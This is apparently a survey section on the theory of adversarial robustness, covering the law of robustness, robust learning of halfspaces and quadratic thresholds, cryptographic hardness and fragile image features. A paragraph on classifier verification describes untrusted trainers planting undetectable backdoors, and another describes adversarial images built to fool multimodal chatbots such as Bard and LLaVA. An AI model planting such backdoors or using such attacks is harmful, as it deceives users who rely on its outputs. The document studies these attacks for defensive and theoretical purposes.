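The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually at least 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump of radius 1 on each training point, whose height equals the point's label. The resulting function has a constant $L$ and takes $N(d+1)$ numbers to specify. To use fewer parameters, we can project the data onto $p/N$ dimensions, which raises $L$ to about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$.

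A deeper network computes for longer, so it might need fewer parameters. For a network with $D$ layers, Bubeck and Sellke's general bound falls to $\sqrt{Nd/(Dp)}$. Applying the same layers repeatedly would increase $D$ without adding parameters, so the formula does not rule out replacing storage with computation. But the factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on $L$, is at most polynomially large. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no example where depth really helps. Distillation, which trains a large network and then a small one to imitate it, does not avoid the bound, because the bound applies to the small network however it was trained.

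Bubeck and Sellke also made an openly speculative estimate for ImageNet, a set of about 14 million photographs. Assuming an effective dimension of a few thousand, they estimated that a robust model might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$. But they cite another estimate that puts the dimension of ImageNet at only about 40. In that case $Nd$ would be about $6\times10^8$, and the networks of 2021 would already have been large enough.

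### Which assumptions the law needs

The limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke construct one with a single adjustable parameter, which can be as large as $2^{2^d}$ and selects one of $2^{2^d}$ functions. For random labels, one of these functions fits at least three quarters of the data and is much smoother than the law would allow. Storing this single parameter takes about $2^d$ bits, which the parameter count doesn't reflect.

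With two layers, this trick fails for ReLU networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that such a network with $w$ neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{N/w}$ to fit noisy labels, up to one logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. This nearly settles the ReLU case of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except along creases, and creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope changes by at most $2L$ at each crease, so we can rewrite the network with bounded weights and apply the counting argument. The proof covers all continuous piecewise-linear units, but the conjecture is still open for smooth ones.

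Isoperimetry matters more for the conclusion that a smooth model needs $Nd$ parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces it with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails, such as those of independent Laplace variables. The original bound still holds if $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61N$. For much larger models the bound drops to about $N\sqrt d/p$, again up to logarithms, and the paper shows that this loss is unavoidable for some distributions. A constant $L$ might then require only about $N\sqrt d$ parameters. For $d=3{,}072$ this is about 55 parameters per example instead of 3,072, ignoring constants. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration condition and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{N/p}$ for general bounded data, so a number of parameters proportional to $N$ may be enough.

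Other work changes the measure of error or of robustness. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law from squared error to a broad family of losses. A more serious problem for classifiers is that multiplying $f$ by 100 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 100 but leaves every predicted label unchanged. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. It shows that, in a finite class of $e^p$ classifiers, any classifier with training error clearly below the best achievable test error has an average distance of at most order $\sqrt{p/(Nd)}$ when $p\ge N$ and $d$ is large. A constant average distance again requires $p$ to be about $Nd$. The result assumes isoperimetry and that no classifier in the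 class has zero test error.

A smooth fit to noisy training labels is also different from low robust error on fresh inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a function fits the training data below the noise level and the product of $L$ and the adversary's radius is small enough, its robust training error is also below the noise level. Its error on fresh data cannot be below that level, so the smooth fit guarantees a gap between training and test performance. The paper's general lower bound on $L$ is of order $N^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so rules out almost no functions.

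A model with more than $Nd$ parameters need not be robust. Peter cites a result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, remain non-robust at every size in the setting they studied. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a learner could avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found in experiments that early stopping helps adversarial training.

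## Halfspaces and other simple classes: where the gap opens and where it closes

The tasks in the last three sections were constructed for proofs, so that a robust classifier would be hard to find, store or run. Halfspaces, which label an input by the sign of $w\cdot x-b$, go back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. Robustness usually adds little to the time needed to learn a halfspace, but for thresholds of quadratic polynomials, a slightly richer class, finding a robust classifier can be intractable even when finding an accurate one is easy.

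As before, $d$ is the input dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's radius. The learner's error may exceed that of the best classifier in the class by at most $\alpha$.

### A robust target and a fragile answer

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. In the agnostic case the labels can be arbitrary, and we write opt for the standard error of the best halfspace. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) separates fragility from inaccuracy by using a classifier's boundary volume, which is the probability that a random input lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. The robust error is at most the standard error plus the boundary volume, by the same inequality that made unlabelled data useful.

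Every halfspace has a small boundary volume. An input's distance from the hyperplane depends only on its perpendicular component, which follows a standard Gaussian, whose density never exceeds 0.4. The boundary volume is therefore at most $0.8\varepsilon$, or 0.8% at $\varepsilon=0.01$. A proper learner that found an accurate halfspace would automatically get this robustness.

But the fastest known agnostic algorithm, polynomial regression, is improper. It fits a polynomial $p$ of degree about $1/\alpha^2$ to the labels −1 and +1, then outputs the sign of $p(x)-t$ for some threshold $t$. A polynomial of degree $k$ has roughly $d^k$ coefficients, so the algorithm takes time $d^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The fastest proper algorithm that Lange and Vasilyan cite for Gaussian inputs takes time $d^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^4)}$.

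A polynomial of this degree can be very fragile. For example, when $\alpha=0.1$, the degree allows a classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1x_2\cdots x_{100}$, which changes whenever any one of these coordinates crosses zero. At a radius of 0.01, an adversary can cause this for about 55% of Gaussian inputs, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace. The product is far from any halfspace, so regression would not return exactly this function, but nothing in the algorithm rules out similar fragility. Polynomial regression is fast here because halfspaces have small boundaries and are therefore easy to approximate with low-degree polynomials, but the polynomial it returns need not have a small boundary.

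### Making polynomial regression robust

Lange and Vasilyan change the algorithm so that its output is robust too. They assume the inputs come from a distribution with mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's up to constants, and a density whose logarithm is concave. The standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube both qualify.

The algorithm first controls random noise, whose effect a learner can estimate by sampling. The local noise sensitivity of a classifier $f$ at $x$ is

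$$\phi_f(x)=\Pr_z[f(x+10\varepsilon z)\neq f(x)],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The noise sensitivity of $f$ is the average of $\phi_f(x)$ over the inputs. A point is isolated if $\phi_f(x)$ exceeds about 0.7, which means that most noisy copies of the point get the other label.

The learner minimizes the average of $|p(x)-y|$, as in ordinary regression, but under two constraints. The average of $|p(x+10\varepsilon z)-p(x)|/2$ must be at most $100\varepsilon+\alpha$, and a similar average that penalizes isolated points must be at most $\alpha$. For fixed $x$ and $z$, $p(x)$ and $p(x+10\varepsilon z)$ are linear in the coefficients of $p$, so both constraints are convex and standard optimization methods apply. This step uses a real-valued $p$ because a constraint on the number of changed labels would not be convex.

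A good solution satisfies the constraints. The best halfspace has noise sensitivity at most $60\varepsilon$. It has no isolated points, because at least half of all noise vectors don't push an input towards the hyperplane. A polynomial that approximates this halfspace on both clean and noisy inputs has the same properties up to an error of order $\alpha$.

The learner next turns $p$ into a classifier by drawing a threshold $t$ uniformly from $[-1,1]$. If $p(x)=0.6$, the label is +1 with probability 80%. On average over $t$, the classifier has low error, low noise sensitivity and few isolated points. But there may be no single threshold with all three properties, since an accurate threshold might make the classifier sensitive to noise.

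Averaging over about $100/\alpha^2$ random thresholds would solve this, but the final classifier has to use each threshold in its own part of the input space, and the borders between the parts make it less robust. For $\alpha=0.1$ there would be 10,000 parts, and most inputs could lie within 0.001 of a border. Lange and Vasilyan reduce the number to four. Each threshold has an error, a noise sensitivity and a share of isolated points, so we can plot it as a point in three dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in three dimensions is also a weighted average of at most four of them. The learner tries every set of four thresholds and finds suitable weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$ by linear programming.

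It then cuts the input space into four slabs perpendicular to a random direction, so that slab $i$ contains a fraction $w_i$ of a Gaussian distribution, and uses threshold $t_i$ there. In high dimensions, the inputs that $t_i$ mislabels are also nearly Gaussian along a random direction, once the learner has made that direction nearly perpendicular to their mean. Slab $i$ therefore contains about a fraction $w_i$ of these errors, and the total error is close to the weighted average of the four thresholds' errors. The three borders between slabs add only $O(\varepsilon)$ to the boundary volume.

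The last step, local smoothing, protects against an adversary. Let $g$ be the classifier for one of the thresholds. To label $x$, the algorithm estimates $\phi_g(x)$ and reverses $g(x)$ if more than 80% of noisy copies get the other label. Since isolated points are rare, this changes few labels. Local smoothing is essentially randomized smoothing, a defence that others had already proposed for neural networks.

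Suppose that $\phi_g(x)\le0.1$ and the adversary moves $x$ to $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. The noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ have Gaussian distributions with standard deviation $10\varepsilon$, and the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most 0.05. Therefore, $g$ gives at most 15% of the noisy copies of $x'$ a label other than $g(x)$. If $g(x')=g(x)$, the algorithm keeps this label. If $g(x')\ne g(x)$, at least 85% of the copies disagree with $g(x')$, so the algorithm reverses it. In both cases, $x'$ gets the same final label as $x$. The proof allows for small errors in estimating $\phi_g$.

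The paper's introduction informally states the theorem with a boundary volume of $O(\varepsilon)$, like that of a halfspace, but the formal bound is $O(\varepsilon+\alpha)$, so the robust error is at most $\mathrm{opt}+O(\varepsilon+\alpha)$. To reach $O(\varepsilon)$ boundary volume, the learner must make $\alpha$ as small as $\varepsilon$, which raises the running time to $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$.

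The constants are large. The four classifiers have an average noise sensitivity of up to $200\varepsilon$, plus a term of order $\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with $\phi_g(x)>0.1$ is at most ten times this average. (The published proof uses a factor of 10/9 here, but it should be 10.) The resulting bound on the boundary volume is about $2{,}000\varepsilon$, which is trivial unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. The random slabs also require $\alpha\ge d^{-1/7}$, so $\alpha=0.1$ needs at least ten million dimensions. With that many dimensions, even if we set the constant in the degree to 1, the polynomial has degree 530 and about $10^{2{,}500}$ coefficients.

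Still, robustness adds almost nothing to the theoretical running time. The bound $d^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$ is the same as for ordinary polynomial regression. It also matches, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a lower bound for statistical query algorithms that only have to be accurate. The gap closes here partly because accurate learning already takes so long.

### Checking a classifier that someone else trained

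The restricted form of the output also lets a user verify its robustness. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change a classifier's answers by slightly altering its inputs, and that in general no efficient test can detect it. A trainer who uses Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm can hand over the polynomial's coefficients, the thresholds and the slabs, so that the user can rebuild the classifier and check that it matches the one supplied. For each input $x$, the user then checks that the relevant $\phi_g(x)$ is clearly below 0.1 and that $x$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from any border. If both hold, no alteration within the radius can change the answer, even if the trainer was dishonest. If the trainer was honest, all but an $O(\varepsilon+\alpha)$ fraction of inputs pass. The deterministic version of this test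 assumes that fast randomized algorithms always have fast deterministic equivalents. Without that assumption, the user can build the classifier with their own random noise vectors and accept a small chance of failure. The test takes time $d^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$ per input and does not check accuracy, which the user must either trust the trainer about or measure on labelled data.

### Halfspaces under any distribution

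If the inputs can have any distribution, the cost of robustness depends on how noisy the labels are. The results below mostly concern $\ell_p$ perturbations. Under $\ell_\infty$ the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, and $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. For a halfspace through the origin, the adversary's best attack has a simple formula. It lowers $y(w\cdot x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, so the halfspace is robustly right on $x$ if and only if

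$$y\,(w\cdot x)\;>\;\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q .$$

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $q=1$ and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$, as in the attack on the two Gaussian clouds. Learning a halfspace robustly is therefore the same problem as learning one with a margin, where every input should lie on the correct side of the hyperplane and at least a given distance from it.

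When some halfspace is robustly right on all inputs, the condition above is convex in $w$, so a solution is easy to find. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with no loss of radius. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extended this to any perturbation set with a fast separation oracle, which is a procedure that takes a point $z$ and either confirms that $z$ lies in $U(x)$ or returns a hyperplane separating $z$ from $U(x)$. The learner proposes a halfspace, uses the oracle to look for an altered training example that the halfspace gets wrong, and narrows the search for $w$ with that example. The perturbation set need not be convex, because a halfspace that is right on every point of a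 set is also right on every weighted average of those points. The method could therefore cover small rotations of a picture, if a fast oracle for them exists.

Without such an oracle, even checking whether a given halfspace is robustly correct on an example would be hard. Montasser and colleagues proved that any fast way to do this check also yields an approximate separation oracle for the convex hull of the example's perturbation set.

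Halfspaces can also be learned robustly by a proper learner, unlike the classifiers with private flaws. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that if $U(x)$ is $x$ plus a fixed symmetric convex set, the patterns of robust mistakes that halfspaces can make have VC dimension at most $d+1$. One call to RERM on a moderate sample is therefore enough, without the voting that Montasser uses to reduce robust learning to RERM for general classes.

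### Noisy labels

Now suppose each label is flipped at random with probability $\eta<1/2$. The hinge loss, the usual convex loss for learning with a margin, grows with a misclassified example's distance from the hyperplane, so flipped examples far away would dominate. Montasser and colleagues use a loss with two slopes, in a ratio of about $\eta$ to $1-\eta$, so that the effects of distance on flipped and unflipped examples nearly cancel beyond the margin. For $\eta=0.2$, the average loss is about 0.32 for every input whose margin is at least $\varepsilon$ and rises to about 0.8 on the hyperplane. Gradient-based methods can minimize this loss in polynomial time.

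An input with a margin just below $\varepsilon$ is penalized only slightly more than one with a margin just above it. The main theorem is stated for the full radius $\varepsilon$, but the proof guarantees a robust error of at most $\eta+\alpha$ only at radius $\varepsilon/2$. According to a remark in the paper, the radius can be improved to $(1-c)\varepsilon$ for any constant $c>0$.

If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, even accurate learning is intractable for the worst distributions. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) therefore relaxes the goal. For example, the learner's halfspace might have to withstand perturbations only up to radius $0.9\varepsilon$, and its robust error at that radius may be up to 1.1 times the best halfspace's robust error at radius $\varepsilon$, plus $\alpha$.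 The inputs have norm at most 1, in the same norm used to measure the perturbations.

Their algorithm uses an online learner, which sees examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly with margin $\varepsilon$, the online learner makes at most $M$ mistakes. In the agnostic problem, some training examples have labels that even the best halfspace gets wrong, and these would mislead it. The algorithm therefore guesses which examples to trust:

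1. It runs the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get a halfspace.
2. With probability 1/2, it stops and returns this halfspace.
3. Otherwise, it picks a random training example that the halfspace gets wrong, adds it to the list and starts again.

Let $1+\delta$ be the permitted ratio between the two robust errors. As long as the current halfspace makes more than $1+\delta$ times as many mistakes as the best one, the best halfspace gets a randomly chosen mistake right with probability at least $\delta/2$. After at most $M+1$ such picks, the algorithm must have found a good halfspace, since otherwise the online learner would exceed its mistake bound. A single run therefore succeeds with probability at least $(\delta/4)^{M+1}$, and the algorithm repeats the run often enough to succeed. With $\delta=0.1$ and $M=100$, this would take about $10^{162}$ runs.

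The running time depends on the norm through $M$. For any fixed finite $p\ge2$, $M$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the total time is $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $d/\alpha$. For $\ell_\infty$, $M$ is of order $(\log d)/\varepsilon^2$, so the time becomes $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in $1/\alpha$. The Euclidean version improves on a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi. Its running time would be exponential in $d$ in Lange and Vasilyan's setting, where a typical input has length $\sqrt d$, because scaling such inputs to the unit ball turns $1/\varepsilon^2$ into $d/\varepsilon^2$.

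Diakonikolas and colleagues also concluded that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations are provably harder for proper learners. They showed that a running time of $d^{o(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, even multiplied by any function of $1/\varepsilon$ and a polynomial in $1/\alpha$, would contradict the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. This hypothesis is stronger than the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refute both. The 2019 lower bound for Euclidean perturbations assumed the ordinary hypothesis, so neither lower bound is now supported. A slightly weaker assumption about 3-SAT may still give similar bounds, and the new algorithms do not lead to a faster learner. For now, though, the difference between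 the norms is only in the running times of the best known algorithms.

### Quadratic thresholds

A degree-2 polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. If some quadratic fits all the labels, accurate learning is easy because the learner can treat each product $x_ix_j$ as a new feature and look for a halfspace. The number of features is polynomial in $d$, about 500,000 when $d=1{,}000$.

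Robustness is harder even for one example. Against a halfspace, the adversary can choose each coordinate's shift separately, but against a quadratic, the best shift of one coordinate depends on the others. Finding the maximum $M$ of $q(x)=\sum_{i<j}a_{ij}x_ix_j$ over all strings of −1s and +1s is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

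Awasthi and colleagues build this problem into a learning task. They add a coordinate $z$ and consider the classifier that outputs the sign of $q(x)-z$. At $x=0$ and $z=2\varepsilon$, its value is $-2\varepsilon$, so the label is −1. An adversary who can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can lower $z$ to $\varepsilon$ and raise $q(x)$ to $\varepsilon^2M$. The label stays the same under every attack if and only if

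$$\varepsilon^2M<\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M<\frac1\varepsilon .$$

A constant classifier is robust on this example, so the example alone does not make learning hard. Awasthi and colleagues add on the order of $d^2$ more examples, which force any quadratic that labels them all correctly to resemble $q(x)-z$. A fast learner that either returned a robust quadratic or reported failure would then reveal whether $M$ is well below or well above $1/\varepsilon$.

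The hardness results assume that NP differs from RP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Under this assumption, for any constant below 1/4, no fast learner can reliably find a quadratic with robust error at most that constant, even when one with robust error zero exists. A fast learner that is allowed a smaller radius must still shrink it by a factor of about the square root of the ratio within which $M$ is hard to approximate. Earlier work put that ratio at some power of $\log d$, under a somewhat stronger assumption.

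A fast algorithm comes close to this limit. It replaces each coordinate's shift with a vector, which makes the adversary's problem convex, and then uses a random Gaussian vector to turn the solution back into numbers. The resulting attack does at least as much damage as the best attack within $\varepsilon$, but its shifts can be $O(\sqrt{\log d})$ times as large. If some quadratic is robust at radius $\varepsilon$, a learner that corrects its candidates with these attacks finds one that is robust at $\varepsilon$ divided by the same factor. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is about 2.8, so the reduction in radius is modest unless the hidden constant is large.

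The hardness results apply only to proper learners, which must output a quadratic threshold. An improper learner might avoid the obstacle, as with three conjunctions joined by "or". The proof also uses artificial training examples. But the class itself was not designed to be hard, unlike the cryptographic tasks, and it is easy to learn properly without an adversary.

Awasthi and colleagues also adapted their attack to neural networks with one hidden layer. They tested it on a network adversarially trained on MNIST with pixel shifts of up to 0.3, using 800 digits on which a standard gradient-based attack had failed. The new attack succeeded on 244 of them. Each run took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. Robust accuracy measured with a fast attack can therefore be too optimistic, because the attack can miss harmful alterations.

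### Where robustness costs extra time

The table also includes monotone conjunctions, for which the ordinary striking-out algorithm is already robust to $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution.

| Class and labels | Distribution | Perturbation | Does robustness cost extra time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, arbitrary labels | Subgaussian and log-concave, variance 1 in every direction | Euclidean | Almost none; both take $d^{\tilde O(1/\alpha^2)}$ |
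| Halfspaces, one of them robustly right everywhere | Any | Any $x$ plus a fixed symmetric convex set, with a fast separation oracle | No, both are polynomial |
| Halfspaces, randomly flipped labels | Any with margin $\varepsilon$ before the flips | $\ell_p$ | No, both are polynomial, but the radius shrinks slightly |
| Halfspaces, arbitrary labels, proper learner | Any on the unit ball | $\ell_p$ with $2\le p<\infty$ | No clear comparison, as standard learning is intractable; the relaxed robust problem takes $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d/\alpha)$ |
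| Halfspaces, arbitrary labels, proper learner | Any on the unit ball | $\ell_\infty$ | As above, but with $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\alpha)$ |
| Quadratic thresholds, one of them robustly right everywhere, proper learner | Any | $\ell_\infty$ | Yes at the full radius, if NP differs from RP; polynomial if the radius may shrink by $O(\sqrt{\log d})$ |
| Monotone conjunctions, correct labels | Uniform on $n$ bits | Up to $\log n$ flips, exact-in-the-ball | No, both are polynomial |

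## Do natural tasks resemble the constructed ones?

Theorems establish how much extra time it takes to learn a robust classifier for halfspaces and quadratic thresholds, but no such theorems exist for photographs or speech. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues suggested that computational hardness might explain adversarial examples there too. Whether it does depends on how closely these tasks resemble the constructed ones.

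### Four premises

Applied to photographs, the explanation needs four premises:

1. An efficient robust classifier exists. The usual evidence is that people recognize slightly altered pictures.
2. A moderate number of examples is enough to identify one.
3. Photographs contain fragile features, which predict the label but which a small perturbation can change. They play the part of the label coordinate, so ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust.
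4. Without the fragile features, no fast algorithm can learn the task.

If all four premises are true, image classification belongs to World 4. If the first is false, it belongs to World 1 when no robust classifier exists, and to World 2 when robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run. If only the second is false, it belongs to World 3, and if only the fourth is false, to World 5. The third premise is consistent with every world because it explains only why accurate classifiers are easy to find, so evidence of fragile features is not evidence that robust classifiers are hard to learn.

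Human vision is weaker support for the first premise than it seems. An attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects a network's output but can't do the same for a person, so nobody has attacked people as thoroughly as networks. Even if people are robust, their vision took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so it shows that a robust classifier exists but not that one can be found quickly.

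The sample bounds alone do not establish the second premise. For a network with 100 million 32-bit parameters, the bound for finite classes requires about $2\times10^{11}$ examples to guarantee 1% robust error, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. But that many examples may not be necessary. Networks often generalize from far fewer than such bounds require, so the premise may still be true.

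### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues examined the fourth premise by asking what else would follow from it. Their converse theorem concerns tasks $(D_0,D_1)$ drawn at random from a family, under two conditions:

- Each task has a classifier $R$ that, with probability at least 0.9, is right on every altered version of a fresh input.
- There is one efficient attack $P$ against which every efficiently learned classifier is right with probability at most 0.6.

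If both hold, one-way functions exist.

The proof compares $D_0'$ and $D_1'$, the distributions that result when $P$ alters inputs from $D_0$ (label 0) and $D_1$ (label 1). The classifier $R$ answers 1 with probability at least 0.9 on $D_1'$ and at most 0.1 on $D_0'$, so the two distributions differ by at least 0.8 in the probability that $R$ answers 1. Yet an efficient algorithm that sees training examples is right at most 60% of the time, so its probability of answering 1 is at most 0.2 higher on $D_1'$ than on $D_0'$. By a standard theorem in cryptography, two distributions that are this far apart but this hard for every efficient algorithm to distinguish yield a one-way function.

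The function's input is all the random bits needed to choose a task, generate training examples, pick a label $b$, draw a fresh input with that label and run $P$ on it. Its output is the training examples and the altered input, without $b$. If one-way functions did not exist, a fast algorithm could take a typical output and draw a nearly random choice from the inputs that produce it, including a value for $b$. With enough training examples, the best guess of $b$ is right about 90% of the time. The drawn value is wrong at most twice as often as the best guess, so it is right at least about 80% of the time. This would be a fast way to learn a classifier that beats the 60% limit, which contradicts the second condition.

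Some hard tasks would even yield public-key encryption. Suppose a learner can generate fresh examples, as in the task with hidden sparse checks. To send a secret bit $b$, someone could draw an example with label $b$ and alter it with $P$, and only a person who had $R$ could read the bit. This scheme also requires a way to generate a task together with its robust classifier, which Degwekar and colleagues point out may be impossible for natural tasks.

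They would be very surprised to find cryptography in image classification, so they optimistically suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier belong to World 5.

The theorem supports this reading only as far as we share their surprise. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the conclusion is not absurd in itself. Hard problems also arise without anyone designing them, as decoding noisy codewords did. But it would be strange if photographs contained a hard problem together with a solution that people can apply at a glance.

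The proof also needs a fast way to generate tasks and examples. Image generators come close to providing the examples, but it is less clear what the family of tasks would be, because CIFAR-10 is a single task.

### One attack against all learners

Degwekar and colleagues point out that requiring a single attack to defeat every efficient learner strengthens the hardness results but weakens the converse. Real attackers usually inspect a trained network and compute a perturbation for that network.

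Suppose instead that the attack may query the classifier it is trying to fool, and must succeed at least 40% of the time. Nobody knows how to build a one-way function from a task that is hard in this weaker sense. For every time limit $T$, a game-theoretic argument gives one attack that works against all learners that run for at most $T$ steps. But this attack may take much longer than $T$ to run, and a learner with more time might defeat it. So this doesn't give a one-way function, which must be computable within one fixed polynomial time and resist inverters that run in any polynomial time.

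Image classification could therefore be hard to learn robustly even if it conceals no cryptography. At least one well-known fixed attack on images does not meet the stronger condition. Attack-Bard is a set of 200 pictures that researchers altered in 2023 to fool several stand-in models at once, hoping to fool Google's chatbot Bard too. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that read both images and text on these pictures, with 30 possible answers per picture. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, scored 69.5% on the original pictures and 38.0% on the altered ones. Delta2-LLaVA, which had extensive adversarial training, scored 62.0% on both. Other fixed attacks may be stronger, but this one did not lower the accuracy of an efficiently trained model.

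### Attackers with limited time

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks where harmful alterations exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the secret key. The construction starts with any task and any classifier $h$ for it that is accurate but vulnerable. It adds to each input $x$ a short signature of $x$ and the public key, encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It outputs $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and flags tampering otherwise.

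An efficient attacker who changes $x$ needs a valid signature for the changed version. The attacker could try to substitute its own key, but because of the code, this would require changing a constant fraction of the encoded key. An attacker with unlimited time can change $x$ just enough to fool $h$ and then try all possible signatures. If the signature has 256 bits, this attack changes at most 256 bits more than an attack on $h$ alone.

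If the original task is one of the cryptographic ones, then on the new task, as on the original, no efficient learner can find a classifier that withstands attackers with unlimited time. But against attackers with limited time, $h$ can copy the label coordinate, because the signature protects that coordinate too. A learner can easily find this $h$, so the obstacle of World 4 disappears when attackers have limited time and the classifier may report tampering.

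Some systems, such as one that reads traffic signs, must always answer. Garg and colleagues construct a second task for such systems. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 contain many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, because spoiling every copy takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, which only an attacker with unlimited computing power can do. The robust error is therefore 1/2 against unlimited attackers and close to zero against efficient ones.

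These tasks also exist only if some problems are computationally hard. Suppose examples are easy to generate and, against some learner, efficient attackers succeed with probability at most $\alpha$ while computationally unlimited attackers succeed with probability at least $\beta$. Garg and colleagues proved that if $\beta$ is noticeably larger than $\alpha$, some problems in NP are hard on average. To prove this, they train a classifier $f$, draw a fresh example $(x,y)$, and write a Boolean formula whose solutions encode the altered inputs $z\in U(x)$ with $f(z)\neq y$. The formula has a solution with probability at least $\beta$, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most $\alpha$.

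To widen the gap, the proof combines many such formulas into one problem, which is to solve a fraction $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ of them. This problem almost always has a solution. When it is repeated many times, an efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of solving every copy.

This conclusion is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, because whoever generates the formula does not have to know a solution. Garg and colleagues leave open whether one-way functions follow too.

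On some distributions, limiting the attacker's time does not help. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered inputs with $n$ independent coordinates, a few of which an adversary may change to any values. They measured error against the true concept, as in the exact-in-the-ball definition. If a classifier has a constant standard error, a polynomial-time attack that changes about $\sqrt n$ coordinates makes it wrong on almost every input. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt n$ is about 55. The theorem does not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent, or to the signature tasks, because a signature depends on the message.

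For ordinary image networks, limiting the attacker's computing time makes little difference, because standard attacks quickly find harmful alterations. The limit matters more for networks that seem robust. RobustBench, the main public benchmark, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and invites researchers to submit stronger ones. It can therefore measure robustness only against known, efficient attacks. If a network had harmful alterations that no fast attack could find, its score would be higher than its true robust accuracy.

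### Fragile features in real images

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks rely on features that are predictive but fragile (summarized in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026). They altered each training picture slightly until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled it with that label. For example, a slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

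Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained features that also occur in real pictures of the new class. In one version, the wrong labels were random, and only the fragile features could predict them. In another, each class always received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. The visible shapes then also predicted the wrong label, but the network still learned some of the fragile features.

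A third data set kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted many attacks. This suggests that robust features are not hard to learn once the fragile ones are gone. But the researchers needed a robust network to make the data set, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to find those features in the original pictures.

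These experiments support the third premise, and later work found that biomedical images, like everyday photographs, contain fragile features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature useful if it correlates with a class, and nonrobust if a tiny perturbation can make it correlate with a different class. Such features tend to look like noise to people.

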